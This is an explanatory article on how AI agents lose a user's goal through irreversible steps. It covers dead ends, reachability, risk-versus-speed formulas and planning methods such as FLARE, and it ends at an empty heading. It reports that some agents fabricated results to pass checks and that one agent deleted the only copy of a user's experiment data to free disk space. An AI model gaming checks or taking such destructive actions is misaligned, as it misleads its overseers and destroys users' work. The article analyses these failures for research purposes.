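# When an AI Agent's Step-by-Step Gains Put the User's Goal out of Reach

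## What it means for an action to put the goal out of reach

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, such as booking travel, editing a codebase or steering a car. After each action, it observes the result and chooses what to do next. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses each action and software tools carry it out. Goal loss is a step after which no sequence of actions can achieve what the user wanted. The agent may keep working long afterwards, and every step may look like progress, including the one that made the goal unreachable.

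The problem is older than language models. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have long studied "dead ends". Language-model agents add access to other people's files, money and accounts. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which a later message can correct, with an agent's wrong action, which can change the world permanently. An early irreversible action also leaves the agent with fewer possible corrections.

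### States, actions and reachability

A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters to the task. An action is a command that may change the state. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. A reward is a number that rates how well an action or a run turned out, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. A local score rates the next action without counting what that action makes possible or impossible later.

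Here, "state" means the condition of the world, whether or not the agent has observed it, because something the agent never observed can put the goal out of reach. Writers on language-model agents sometimes use the word differently. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the state is the set of observations the agent has received so far.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical study of the resources needed to compute with AI agents, defines goal loss with a yes-or-no test of whether the goal can still be reached. A goal state is any state in which the user's end goal is achieved within its deadline and budget. The reachability indicator R(state) equals 1 if some finite sequence of available actions leads from that state to a goal state, and 0 otherwise. Goal loss is a step from a state with R = 1 to a state with R = 0, which is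 called a dead end.

A run can contain at most one goal loss under this definition. A dead end has no route to the goal, so no later action can lead from it back to a state with R = 1. The available actions include any undo command, so deleting a file leaves R at 1 if the agent can restore the file from a backup.

Wang assumes a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, and cautions that the agent may be unable to compute R while it works. R is a fact about the world and the available actions, and an analyst can often determine it only afterwards.

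A run can also continue when R = 0. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to patients. It defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatment follows, though treatment can continue. Its counterpart is a "rescue" state, from which at least one suitable treatment exists at every later step until the patient recovers, but someone still has to find those treatments. Similarly, when R = 1, a route to the goal exists, but the agent may not take it.

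### A trip to a hearing

Suppose a user must be at a hearing in another city at 9:00 tomorrow morning and gives an agent 900 dollars to arrange the trip. Only one flight arrives in time. It lands this evening and costs 420 dollars, and the cheapest room for the night costs 180, so the trip costs 600. The agent ranks flights by fare, buys a non-refundable 310-dollar ticket for a plane that lands at 10:40 tomorrow morning, and receives a confirmation number. It now has 590 dollars, which is 10 dollars less than it needs to get the user to the hearing on time.

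R was 1 before the purchase and is 0 after it. No error message appeared, because the purchase succeeded. The agent can then add the flight to the user's calendar and order a taxi from the airport, and both actions will succeed too.

A description of the state must include money to show the loss. If it recorded only bookings, it would change from "no flight" to "one flight", which looks like progress. The state must also include time, because the evening flight will leave whether or not the agent has finished comparing fares. It must also include permissions, which Wang lists alongside files and database rows. If the user's employer allows the agent one air purchase per trip, buying the wrong ticket for 50 dollars puts the goal out of reach even with 850 dollars still in the account.

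Small changes to the ticket change the verdict:

| What the agent buys first | Money left | Can it still buy the right flight and room? | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | Yes | 1 |
| Late flight, 310, non-refundable | 590 | No, it is 10 dollars short | 0 |
| Late flight, 310, refundable at once | 590, or 900 after cancelling | Yes | 1 |
| Late flight, 310, refund arrives next week | 590 until after the hearing | No | 0 |
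| Late flight, 300, non-refundable | 600 | Yes, exactly | 1 |

The agent makes the same error of judgment in every row after the first. With the refundable ticket, it needs to recover only 10 of the 310 dollars, so even a 300-dollar cancellation fee would leave the goal reachable. The money spent on the 300-dollar ticket is wasted and nobody can recover it, but the user still gets to the hearing.

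An action can therefore be irreversible without putting the goal out of reach, and planning research separates the two. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) sorts planning problems into four classes. In "undirected" problems, the agent can reverse every action. In "harmless" problems, it cannot reverse some actions, but none of them leads to a dead end. "Recognized" problems contain dead ends, but the planner's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal is infinite at all of them. In "unrecognized" problems, the estimate is finite at some dead ends, so a search can enter one without detecting it. An agent that ranks flights by fare puts itself in this last and worst class, because a fare doesn't show whether the rest of the trip is affordable.

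Delay is a milder harm. An agent that spends an hour on hotel reviews, or buys a refundable ticket to the wrong airport and cancels it, has made the user wait, but R is still 1. Wang calls a task "fully reversible" if detours may happen but none of them makes the goal unreachable. When there is a deadline, though, delay can also put the goal out of reach. If sales for the evening flight close at 17:00, an agent still reading reviews at 16:50 has only lost time, but if it keeps reading until 17:00, it can no longer book the flight.

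The user could add another 10 dollars and get to the hearing, but that would change the goal, which included the 900-dollar limit.

### When success is a matter of probability

In most real tasks, it is uncertain whether the goal will be reached, because airlines cancel flights and servers go down. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, use the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. They define P*(s) as the probability of eventually reaching the goal from state s under the best possible policy. A dead end is a state with P*(s) = 0. In a deterministic world, the best policy either reaches the goal or does not, so P* is always 1 or 0 and equals R.

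The graded version detects damage that a yes-or-no test misses. Suppose the direct flight in the example succeeds 98 times in 100, and the agent can also buy a non-refundable 380-dollar ticket that lands this evening if the traveller makes a tight connection, which happens 80 times in 100. Buying the connecting ticket leaves 520 dollars, too little for the direct flight and a room, so P* falls from 0.98 to 0.80. R, read as "some route still exists", does not change. If the traveller then misses the connection, P* drops to zero, and a strict reading dates the goal loss to that moment, which nobody chose, instead of to the earlier decision to buy the ticket.

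An action that lowers P* can still be rational. Kolobov and his co-authors describe someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost guarantee arrival, while an ordinary flight with a layover is far cheaper but riskier. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the rational choice. For an ascent of Everest, where failure may mean death, they propose maximising the probability of success first and comparing costs only among the policies that tie. Missing a court hearing is presumably closer to failing on Everest than to missing a concert, but the agent cannot tell that from the fares.

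### How a loss stays quiet

The loss of a goal is quiet when the step that causes it scores well locally and triggers no warning. The 310-dollar ticket, for example, was the cheapest on the page, and the only feedback was a confirmation number.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. An agent that was building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. Each step was reasonable on its own, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. This put the user's end goal out of reach if that goal included keeping the experiment, as it surely did, though users state such wishes only in part. On a narrower reading, where the goal was only to deliver the project,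 the agent achieved it.

The case comes from a study of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging each decision by what the agent knew at the time. After that mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Neither figure measures how often a mistake put the goal out of reach. The goal was evidently still reachable in the runs where the agent recovered, but the failed runs include both some where it was lost and some that a better agent could have saved. R also differs from the annotators' standard because it depends on the world, not on what the agent knew. An agent misled by a wrong arrival time on the airline's website would therefore lose the goal without making a mistake in the annotators' sense.

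There may be evidence of an error even when no alarm goes off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The figures cover errors of all kinds and the sample is small, but they fit the example well, since the arrival time of 10:40 was on the page when the agent clicked "buy".

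### Commitment to a goal and commitment to a plan

An agent is useless if it gives up at the first obstacle or never changes course. Philosophers and computer scientists studied this problem long before language models, and their main result is a distinction between commitment to a goal and commitment to a plan. An agent committed to the goal keeps trying to get the user to the hearing, while one committed to a plan keeps trying to do so in one particular way, such as flying on the cheapest ticket.

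In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, intentions are partial plans that people fill in as circumstances change and tend not to reopen. This stability lets people coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A travel agent that reconsidered the flight after every search could never book the room. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned the idea into a specification for artificial agents that defines how firmly an agent holds a goal by the conditions under which it may drop it.

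*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares three rules for when an agent should drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops it if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the corresponding goal. Each rule can apply to ends or to means, and the paper also mentions a mixed type that can change its ends but will not reconsider its means once it has chosen them. An agent working on someone else's behalf should do almost the opposite, keeping the ends it was given and staying willing to reconsider its means.

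*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, separates goals from plans most sharply. It writes a goal as Goal(s, P, f), where the agent tries to bring about condition s using any of the plans in P and gives up only if condition f becomes true. For the trip, s is that the user is at the hearing within budget, P is the set of possible itineraries, and f is that no itinerary fits the remaining money and time. The agent therefore has no reason to drop the goal when one plan fails, and it can't take a completed plan as proof that the goal has been achieved. In the paper's example, a hungry cat jumps to a chair and then to a table where it has seen food. If somebody moves the food in the meantime, the cat can carry out its plan flawlessly and still not eat.

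All these rules depend on what the agent believes, so they are less useful against losses the agent doesn't notice. A single-minded agent with 590 dollars and a confirmation number still believes the trip is on course, so it will neither drop the goal nor tell the user that the goal is out of reach.

### Incompetence and different goals

In many failed runs, the goal stays within reach until the very end. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* describes two common faults: invalid actions, whose preconditions do not hold, and loops, in which the agent repeats a few actions that bring it no closer to finishing. An agent that keeps submitting a booking form without a passport number is incompetent, but it has not bought anything. In Wang's model, an action the environment cannot execute leaves the state unchanged, so it cannot put the goal out of reach. The exception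 is again a limited resource. If the agent may take only 50 steps, each wasted attempt uses one up, and eventually too few remain to reach the goal.

Besides P*, Kolobov and colleagues define the probability of success under a particular policy. An incompetent agent has a low probability of success under its own policy while P* stays high, because a route to the goal exists but the agent does not find it. Goal loss lowers P* itself, so replacing the agent with a better one at that point no longer helps.

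An agent may also be pursuing something other than the user's goal. Rahman and colleagues found agents that fabricated a result instead of computing it, so that the run would pass its check. Such an agent may not pursue the real goal even though it is still reachable. An observer cannot tell from a single purchase which failure has occurred, because an agent that only minimises the fare would also buy the 310-dollar ticket. A second trial can help distinguish the two if the agent is told before the purchase that the plane lands at 10:40 and that 590 dollars will not cover the alternative. An agent trying to get the user to the hearing should then choose the 420-dollar flight, while one that only minimises the fare has no reason to change its choice.

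## How the risk of losing the goal trades against speed

In the hearing example, a single purchase put the goal out of reach. Longer tasks usually involve many steps, each with a small chance of losing the goal. An agent can often lower that chance by working more slowly, for example by reading the fare conditions before it pays or copying a directory before it deletes anything. Wang proves several theorems that can be used to calculate how much extra effort this caution takes. Wang measures effort in calls, where a call is one request to the agent, which may act on the world before it answers.

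### Survival over many steps

Let q_t be the probability that step t loses the goal, given that no earlier step has. The goal survives the first step with probability 1 − q_1 and the first two with probability (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2). After H steps, the probability of no goal loss is

(1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) ⋯ (1 − q_H).

This holds even if the steps influence one another, because each factor is conditional on the goal still being reachable before that step. At a constant risk of 1% per step, the goal is still reachable after 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The product is only an upper bound on the probability of success, since an agent can keep the goal within reach for 100 steps and still not achieve it.

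Some agents run indefinitely, such as one that looks after a server. Wang proves that the goal then has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the per-step risks q_t add up to a finite number and none of them equals 1. The risk per step therefore has to fall quickly over time. A constant risk is too high, however small it is. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also fall too slowly, because the chance of survival after H steps is 1/(H + 1), which approaches zero. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half.

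### Progress, retry and goal loss

To account for speed, Wang divides a task into L stages that the agent must complete in order. Each call completes the current stage with probability p, loses the goal with probability q, or changes nothing with probability 1 − p − q, in which case the agent can try again.

Within one stage, progress may come on the first call, with probability p, or after one empty call, with probability (1 − p − q)p, or after two, and so on. These terms form a geometric series that adds up to p/(p + q). The probability of an empty call has dropped out, because all that matters is whether progress or goal loss comes first. Every stage must end in progress, so

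probability of success = (p/(p + q))^L.

Each call ends the stage, one way or the other, with probability p + q, so a stage takes 1/(p + q) calls on average. The agent reaches stage j only if it has completed the j − 1 stages before it, which has probability (p/(p + q))^(j − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all L stages gives

expected number of calls = (1 − (p/(p + q))^L)/q.

The count includes only calls made until the agent reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. An agent that doesn't detect the loss will keep making calls, so its actual total is higher.

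### A fast agent and a careful one

The table applies both formulas to a task of 20 stages.

| Agent | p | q | Reaches the goal | Average calls, all runs | Average calls, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.03 | 38% | 21 | 32 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.005 | 72% | 56 | 66 |
| Slow without being careful | 0.3 | 0.015 | 38% | 42 | 63 |
| Fast, with no goal loss | 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 33 | 33 |

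The fast agent makes twice as much progress per call as the careful one but runs six times the risk, so its risk per completed stage is three times as high. The formula depends only on this ratio, because p/(p + q) equals 1/(1 + q/p). The third agent halves both p and q, which doubles the number of calls and leaves success at 38%. Working slowly helps only if it cuts risk by a larger factor than it cuts progress.

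The fast agent's average of 21 calls looks better than it is, since 62% of its runs end early in a dead end.

Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. The careful agent uses about 36 more calls per run and reaches the goal in 34 more runs out of 100, so, ignoring any other damage from a failed run, it is the better choice if reaching the goal is worth more than about 104 calls. If somebody can reset the whole environment after each failure, which is possible in a software sandbox but not with a user's bank account, the fast agent is better because it needs about 55 calls on average for its first success, against 78 for the careful one.

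A limit on calls, which the formulas don't include, can also reverse the ranking. With a limit of 40 calls, the fast agent still succeeds in about 36% of runs, while the careful agent succeeds in about 0.5% because it almost never finishes. With 70 calls, the careful agent is ahead again, at roughly 49% to 38%.

The agent can work faster in some stages than in others. Wang's general formula gives each stage its own p and q and multiplies the results. Suppose the agent can lose the goal only in the last five of the 20 stages. If it works fast through the first 15 and carefully through the rest, it succeeds 92% of the time in about 41 calls. Working carefully throughout gives the same success rate but takes about 66 calls. The saving depends on knowing which stages are dangerous.

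### Why retries cure failed steps but not goal loss

In the model, the agent is certain to succeed when q = 0 and p is above zero. An empty call takes time but leaves the goal reachable, so the agent can keep trying until each stage is complete, which takes L/p calls on average.

When q is above zero, every retry brings another chance of progress and another chance of goal loss, and the ratio between them stays the same however often the agent retries. After a goal loss, there is no route left to retry. To succeed 95% of the time over 20 stages at its present speed, the fast agent would have to cut q from 0.03 to about 0.0015.

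Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, found the same split in a model of multi-step reasoning. A checker accepts or rejects each intermediate result, and the system gets up to R attempts per step. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and an accepted result is wrong with probability at most α, then all N steps are correct with probability at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N. More attempts bring 1 − ρ^R closer to 1 but don't change α, which only a better generator or checker can lower. In their example, 100 steps with ρ = 0.5, R = 12 and α = 0.0002 give a reliability above 95.6%, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. A wrong intermediate result is less final than a goal loss, though, because a later step may still repair it.

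### Tasks in which every route is risky

On some tasks, the agent cannot avoid risking the goal, however careful it is. Wang considers tasks in which every route to the goal includes at least m steps that each have at least a certain probability of losing the goal, called the risk. The agent has to survive all of them, so its probability of success is at most (1 − risk)^m. At a risk of 2%, ten such steps limit the probability of success to 82%, and fifty limit it to 36%. The bound does not depend on the number of calls, so the agent cannot exceed it by using more computation.

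The risk of losing the goal can depend on the agent's accuracy. Wang's environment is deterministic, so the randomness must come from the agent, which sometimes carries out a necessary step incorrectly. A more accurate agent would run a lower risk at the same point, and the ceiling would rise. In an environment with real randomness, a step can be risky even when carried out correctly, and a better agent wouldn't reduce that risk.

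*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related argument about actions that become unwanted when the user changes the instructions midway. If an action can't be exactly undone, a better planner, prompt or model can't remove the extra work of making up for it. The remedy is to change the tools or the workflow, for instance by adding operations that compensate for an action or by postponing irreversible steps. In Wang's bound, such changes would lower the risk or m.

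### The simpler claim that errors multiply

A familiar argument is that an agent which gets each step right with probability p completes L steps with probability p^L. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that this assumes accuracy is constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, an agent with 99% accuracy has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of finishing 693. The paper's experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant in real models.

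This is the special case of Wang's model in which p + q = 1, so every call without progress loses the goal. For the two agents above, it predicts that the fast agent succeeds in one run in 27,000 and the careful one in one run in 29 billion. Both figures are far too low. The formula also wrongly ranks the careful agent below the fast one, because the careful agent makes more calls without progress and each is treated as losing the goal.

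Real agents recover from some errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks, as judged by another language model. Recovery depends heavily on feedback from the environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents usually overlooked their first mistake but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%.

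A version of the claim that uses time instead of steps has had a similar history. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of work, with the minutes measured by how long a human would need. He gave this up in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found in a new analysis that the fitted failure rate per minute fell with task length for every model.

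Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same falling curve, because the hard tasks fail early and leave the easy ones. The curve therefore does not by itself show that agents get safer once they are under way. Mixing also affects Wang's formula. Suppose the fast agent's q is 0 on half of its tasks and 0.06 on the other half. The average is still 0.03, but overall success is 57% instead of 38%. Using an average risk in the formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks, although the agent still fails on most of the dangerous half.

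Zhao's experiments found the opposite effect. In four preregistered tests, two open models performed the same first steps less accurately when the task was twice as long, largely because the prompt contained longer lists. Values of p and q measured on short tasks would then overstate success on long ones.

### Where real agents depart from the model

Wang assumes a deterministic environment in which an empty call changes nothing. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated tools that sometimes time out after doing the work. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. If the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again, the customer receives two messages, and the agent cannot take the second one back. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried blindly succeeded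 in 16 of 25 runs, while one that first checked whether the action had taken effect succeeded in all 25.

Some calls that appear empty are therefore goal losses, or lead to one on the next attempt. If this happened with one in ten of the fast agent's empty calls, q would rise from 0.03 to 0.067 and success over 20 stages would fall from 38% to 12%. Randomness can also help occasionally, as when another traveller cancels and frees a seat on a full flight. But an agent can't plan on that, and the deterministic formula is probably too optimistic for most tasks.

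In the model, repeated calls within a stage are also independent, but errors clustered in Rahman and colleagues' runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If a failure makes progress and goal loss less likely in equal proportion, the agent needs more calls but is no less likely to succeed. If it makes progress less likely and leaves the risk of goal loss unchanged, the agent is also less likely to succeed. For example, if the fast agent's p dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 for the rest of a stage after one empty call, with q unchanged, it would complete all 20 stages in about 9% of runs.

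It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the failed attempts themselves. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that failed attempts stay in the model's context, the text it reads before it answers, and mislead the next attempt. One commercial coding agent solved 76.1% of issues on the first attempt. If its retries were independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three attempts, but the vendor reported 81.2%. Yang's model matches the reported figure, but Yang used that figure to set a free parameter in the model, so the match doesn't test it. Two other agents that started afresh on each attempt also fell far short of the prediction for independent retries. Yang attributes this to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain much of the first agent's shortfall.

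Finally, the formulas take p and q as known. Wang lists their estimation as an open problem and notes that an observer may be unable to tell which of the three outcomes a call had. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates similar probabilities from recorded runs, but so far only in controlled simulations. A small q is especially hard to estimate. An agent with q = 0.03 has about a 5% chance of making 100 calls without losing the goal, so 100 calls without a loss barely distinguish the fast agent, which fails in most of its 20-stage runs, from one that never loses the goal. Quiet losses add further error, because an observer who counts them as progress sets p too high and q too low.

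## Why choosing the best next step leads into traps

The formulas above take the risk of losing the goal as given, but some of that risk comes from how the agent chooses. In the hearing example, the agent ranked flights by fare, which contains no information about the rest of the trip. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models that reason step by step choose in much the same way, however well they reason about each step. The paper supports this claim with three proofs and an experiment, and proposes a planning method, FLARE, as a remedy.

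### The step-wise greedy policy

Let A(s) be the set of actions available in state s, and let û(s, a) be the local score of action a in that state. A step-wise greedy policy always takes the action with the highest local score:

π_greedy(s) = argmax û(s, a), over all a in A(s).

For a language model, the local score might be how plausible an action seems as the next step. The model may write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in words) before it chooses an action. According to Wang and colleagues, this reasoning improves how the model scores the next step but doesn't account for its later consequences.

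A policy is judged by its return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. The question is how far a greedy policy's return can fall below the best possible return.

### A choice between two flights

A simplified version of the trip has two branches. The agent can buy the late flight, which has a local score of 2 because it is cheaper, or the evening flight, which has a local score of 1. After either purchase, the only remaining action is to travel. The agent gets no reward for either purchase. It gets a reward of M for travelling on the evening flight, because the user gets to the hearing, and nothing for travelling on the late one.

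The greedy policy buys the late flight and ends with a return of 0, while the best policy gets M. The scores don't limit M, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. Wang and colleagues prove that for any score that ranks one action above another, and for any M, there is a deterministic two-step environment in which the greedy policy gets a return of 0 and another policy gets at least M.

Beam search keeps several partial plans instead of one. At each depth, it extends every plan it has kept by one action, adds up the local scores and keeps the B plans with the highest totals, where B is the beam's width. With only two flights, a beam of width 2 would keep both. But suppose the page lists nine late flights with a score of 1 each and the evening flight with a score of 0. A beam of width 8 fills up with late flights and drops the evening flight at the first step, before the search reaches the later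 steps where that flight would do better. A beam of width 10 would keep all the flights, but it would still rank the evening flight last if no later score changed the totals. For any fixed width, adding enough late flights would also push the evening flight out of the beam.

One step of lookahead is enough here. The agent simulates each purchase and the journey that follows it, then adds up the rewards, which are 0 + 0 for the late flight and 0 + M for the evening one. "One step" here means one step beyond the action being considered. In an appendix to the paper, depth includes the action itself, so at a depth of 1 the agent would get a reward of 0 for both purchases and fall back on the local score.

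An agent that looks ahead fails in the same way when the reward is beyond its lookahead. Wang and colleagues prove that for any lookahead depth k, there are H-step tasks in which the agent misses ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards, each placed just beyond the last step it simulates. On a 21-step task with k = 4, it misses four. Worst-case examples like this can therefore be built for any planner with limited lookahead, although the example for the greedy policy is the least contrived.

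### Questions as walks through a graph

To find out how often a real model falls into such traps, Wang and colleagues had it answer questions using a knowledge graph. The graph's nodes are entities such as people and places, and its links are relations such as "directed by" or "born in". To find the country where a film's director was born, the agent follows one link from the film to the director, another to the town of birth and a third to the country. Each link it follows is an action, so answering a question means finding a route through the graph.

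For each question, the agent received a part of the graph that contained at least one valid path to the answer, so missing facts could not explain a failure. Only the method of choosing steps changed, while the model, the agent's other components and the scoring stayed the same. The single-step agent chose the step with the best local score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. The lookahead agent simulated two steps for each candidate action, choosing greedily after the first. FLARE, described below, searched a tree of possible futures.

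The researchers identified the traps in advance, without looking at how any agent behaved. They compared the local score of each possible first action with the position it led to. An action counted as a trap if it was among the highest-scoring ones but left the agent much worse off than some alternative, with the answer either unreachable or much further away. Every question in this analysis also had at least one non-trap first action that led to a valid path.

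| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The first error is the first step that leaves every optimal path. Traps and errors both include detours that leave the goal within reach, so they are broader than goal loss. As in Rahman and colleagues' study, the goal may still have been reachable in a run that failed after an error, so the single-step agent's recovery rate of 5.4% depends on its competence as well as the damage done by its errors. The kinds of errors may also have differed between methods, since a planner that avoids the obvious traps makes its remaining errors elsewhere.

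Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how beam search adds up local scores, which amplifies whatever looks relevant nearby. It still answered more questions correctly, perhaps because it kept some alternatives open.

The researchers tested the effect of the first choice most directly by forcing it. The methods performed equally well after a correct first action, and all of them failed after a trap. The researchers report this result without numbers. Taken literally, it means the first step explains most of the difference between the methods. But FLARE reached the answer after 29.7% of its first errors, so many of those errors must have been easier to recover from than a forced trap.

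The trap rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. If the single-step agent chose a trap on 55.6% of all questions and recovered from 5.4% of its errors, it could have answered at most 47% correctly. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the small model the study used by default, it answered at least 64% correctly, averaged over three sets of questions. For beam search, the same calculation gives a maximum of 36%, but the reported accuracy was at least 68%. Perhaps the trap rates cover only questions that contained a trap, or perhaps the model sometimes knew the answer without following the right path. Either way, the rates are useful for comparing the methods but do not show how often an agent falls into a trap on an ordinary question.

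### How FLARE chooses a step

FLARE stands for Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation. It is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which builds a tree of possible futures and spends more simulations on the promising ones. Before each real action, FLARE runs 16 simulations as follows:

1. It starts at the current state and moves down the tree. At each state, it follows the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)). Q is the average outcome of earlier simulations that used the action, N(s) and N(s, a) count visits to the state and uses of the action, and c is 1.4.
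2. When it arrives at a state it has not expanded before, it asks the language model for up to eight promising actions and adds them to the tree.
3. It stops there, or after three steps, and the language model scores the simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others. If the path closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the earlier score.
4. It passes the score back to every action on the path, including the first, and updates their averages.

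After the last simulation, FLARE takes the first action with the highest average outcome, observes the real result and starts again from the new state.

The square root in the formula keeps the search from settling too early. Suppose that after ten simulations, one action averages 0.6 over six uses and another averages 0.4 from one. The formula gives them values of about 1.40 and 1.90, so FLARE next simulates the action with the lower average, because it has been tried less. If FLARE had to act now, it would still take the action that averages 0.6.

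In the hearing example, a simulation that starts with buying the 310-dollar ticket would continue to the search for a room and end with the user still in the air at 9:00. The low score for that path would count against buying the ticket. A simulation that starts with the evening flight would end with the user at the hearing, and its score would count in favour of the more expensive ticket.

FLARE can discard the right action before simulating anything, because the model first lists up to eight actions that look promising. Wang and colleagues stress that the list does not affect how FLARE values the actions on it, but an action missing from the list gets no value. If the model proposed flights by fare, nine cheaper tickets would exclude the evening flight, just as they do in beam search.

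### Accuracy, cost and remaining failures

FLARE had the highest accuracy on all three question sets. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links, ComplexWebQuestions typically need two to four, and GrailQA tests more varied combinations. Accuracy is averaged over four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) in two agent frameworks.

| Method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | GrailQA |
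|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 78.2% | 59.8% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 81.8% | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 84.7% | 66.5% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 89.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% |

Planning partly made up for a model's smaller size. In one framework, the small Llama model with FLARE answered 85.6% of the WebQSP questions, while the much stronger GPT-4o, choosing step by step, answered 78.3%. On ComplexWebQuestions, both answered about 58%.

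With the small model, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) and answered 74.9% of all questions correctly. Without the limit of eight actions, its accuracy fell to 69.5% at 15,000 tokens, and it needed 61,000 tokens to regain the lost accuracy. Without reusing scores, it needed 34,000 tokens for about the same accuracy. The single-step agent used the fewest tokens, but allowing it more hardly improved its results.

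Looking ahead would take more computation in most real tasks, where the planner has no knowledge graph showing exactly where each action leads. An agent that books flights cannot try out a purchase, so it has to predict the result. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model for these predictions. At each step, it makes seven model calls where an ordinary agent makes one: one to propose five actions, five to predict their results and one to choose among them. Even then, it sees only one step ahead. Such a planner can also enter a trap that it failed to predict.

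Wang and colleagues classified by hand 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Short-sighted early choices were the most common type of failure for the single-step agent and beam search. Under FLARE, the agent more often failed by looping or stopping before finding the answer. These failures can happen while the goal is still reachable, so fixing them requires better control of the search rather than more caution at the start. The categories overlap somewhat, because an early choice that puts the answer out of reach is both short-sighted and a dead end.

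### When a greedy choice is far-sighted

The argument against greedy choice depends on what the score leaves out. If the agent scores each action by Q*(s, a), the highest total return it can still achieve after taking that action, the late flight in the two-branch example scores 0 and the evening flight scores M. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action is greedy by the formula above, yet it makes the best possible choice at every step. FLARE also ends each round of simulations by taking the action with the highest estimated value.

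Wang and colleagues state that they do not assume the score reflects future return, and their proof of unlimited loss fixes the score before constructing an environment in which following it fails. But a model's score need not stay fixed while the environment varies, because a model given details such as "arrives 10:40" and "non-refundable" can rate the same ticket differently when those details change. It can also calculate in its chain of thought that 590 dollars will not cover the other flight and a room. Because Wang and colleagues define a reasoning model's policy as following a local score, their proofs show that a purely local score is not enough for planning, but not that reasoning models cannot plan.

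The paper's own test on household tasks supports the same conclusion. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home, an agent must find objects and use them in the right order, and some plausible actions make the task impossible to finish. The prompted agents and FLARE used GPT-4o mini. ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and acting, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. Adding beam search raised this to 66.7%, and adding FLARE raised it to 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on the rewards it receives, reached 77.4% when it reasoned before acting.

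Across 200 tasks, the gap between FLARE and the trained policy is less than one task. Wang and colleagues credit the trained policy with "partial" lookahead, but it had no search tree when it chose an action. Training can build an action's consequences into the policy beforehand, whereas FLARE works them out at each step. The results support the view that an agent has to take consequences into account when choosing, but they don't show that it needs an explicit search to do so.

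### Tests on newer models

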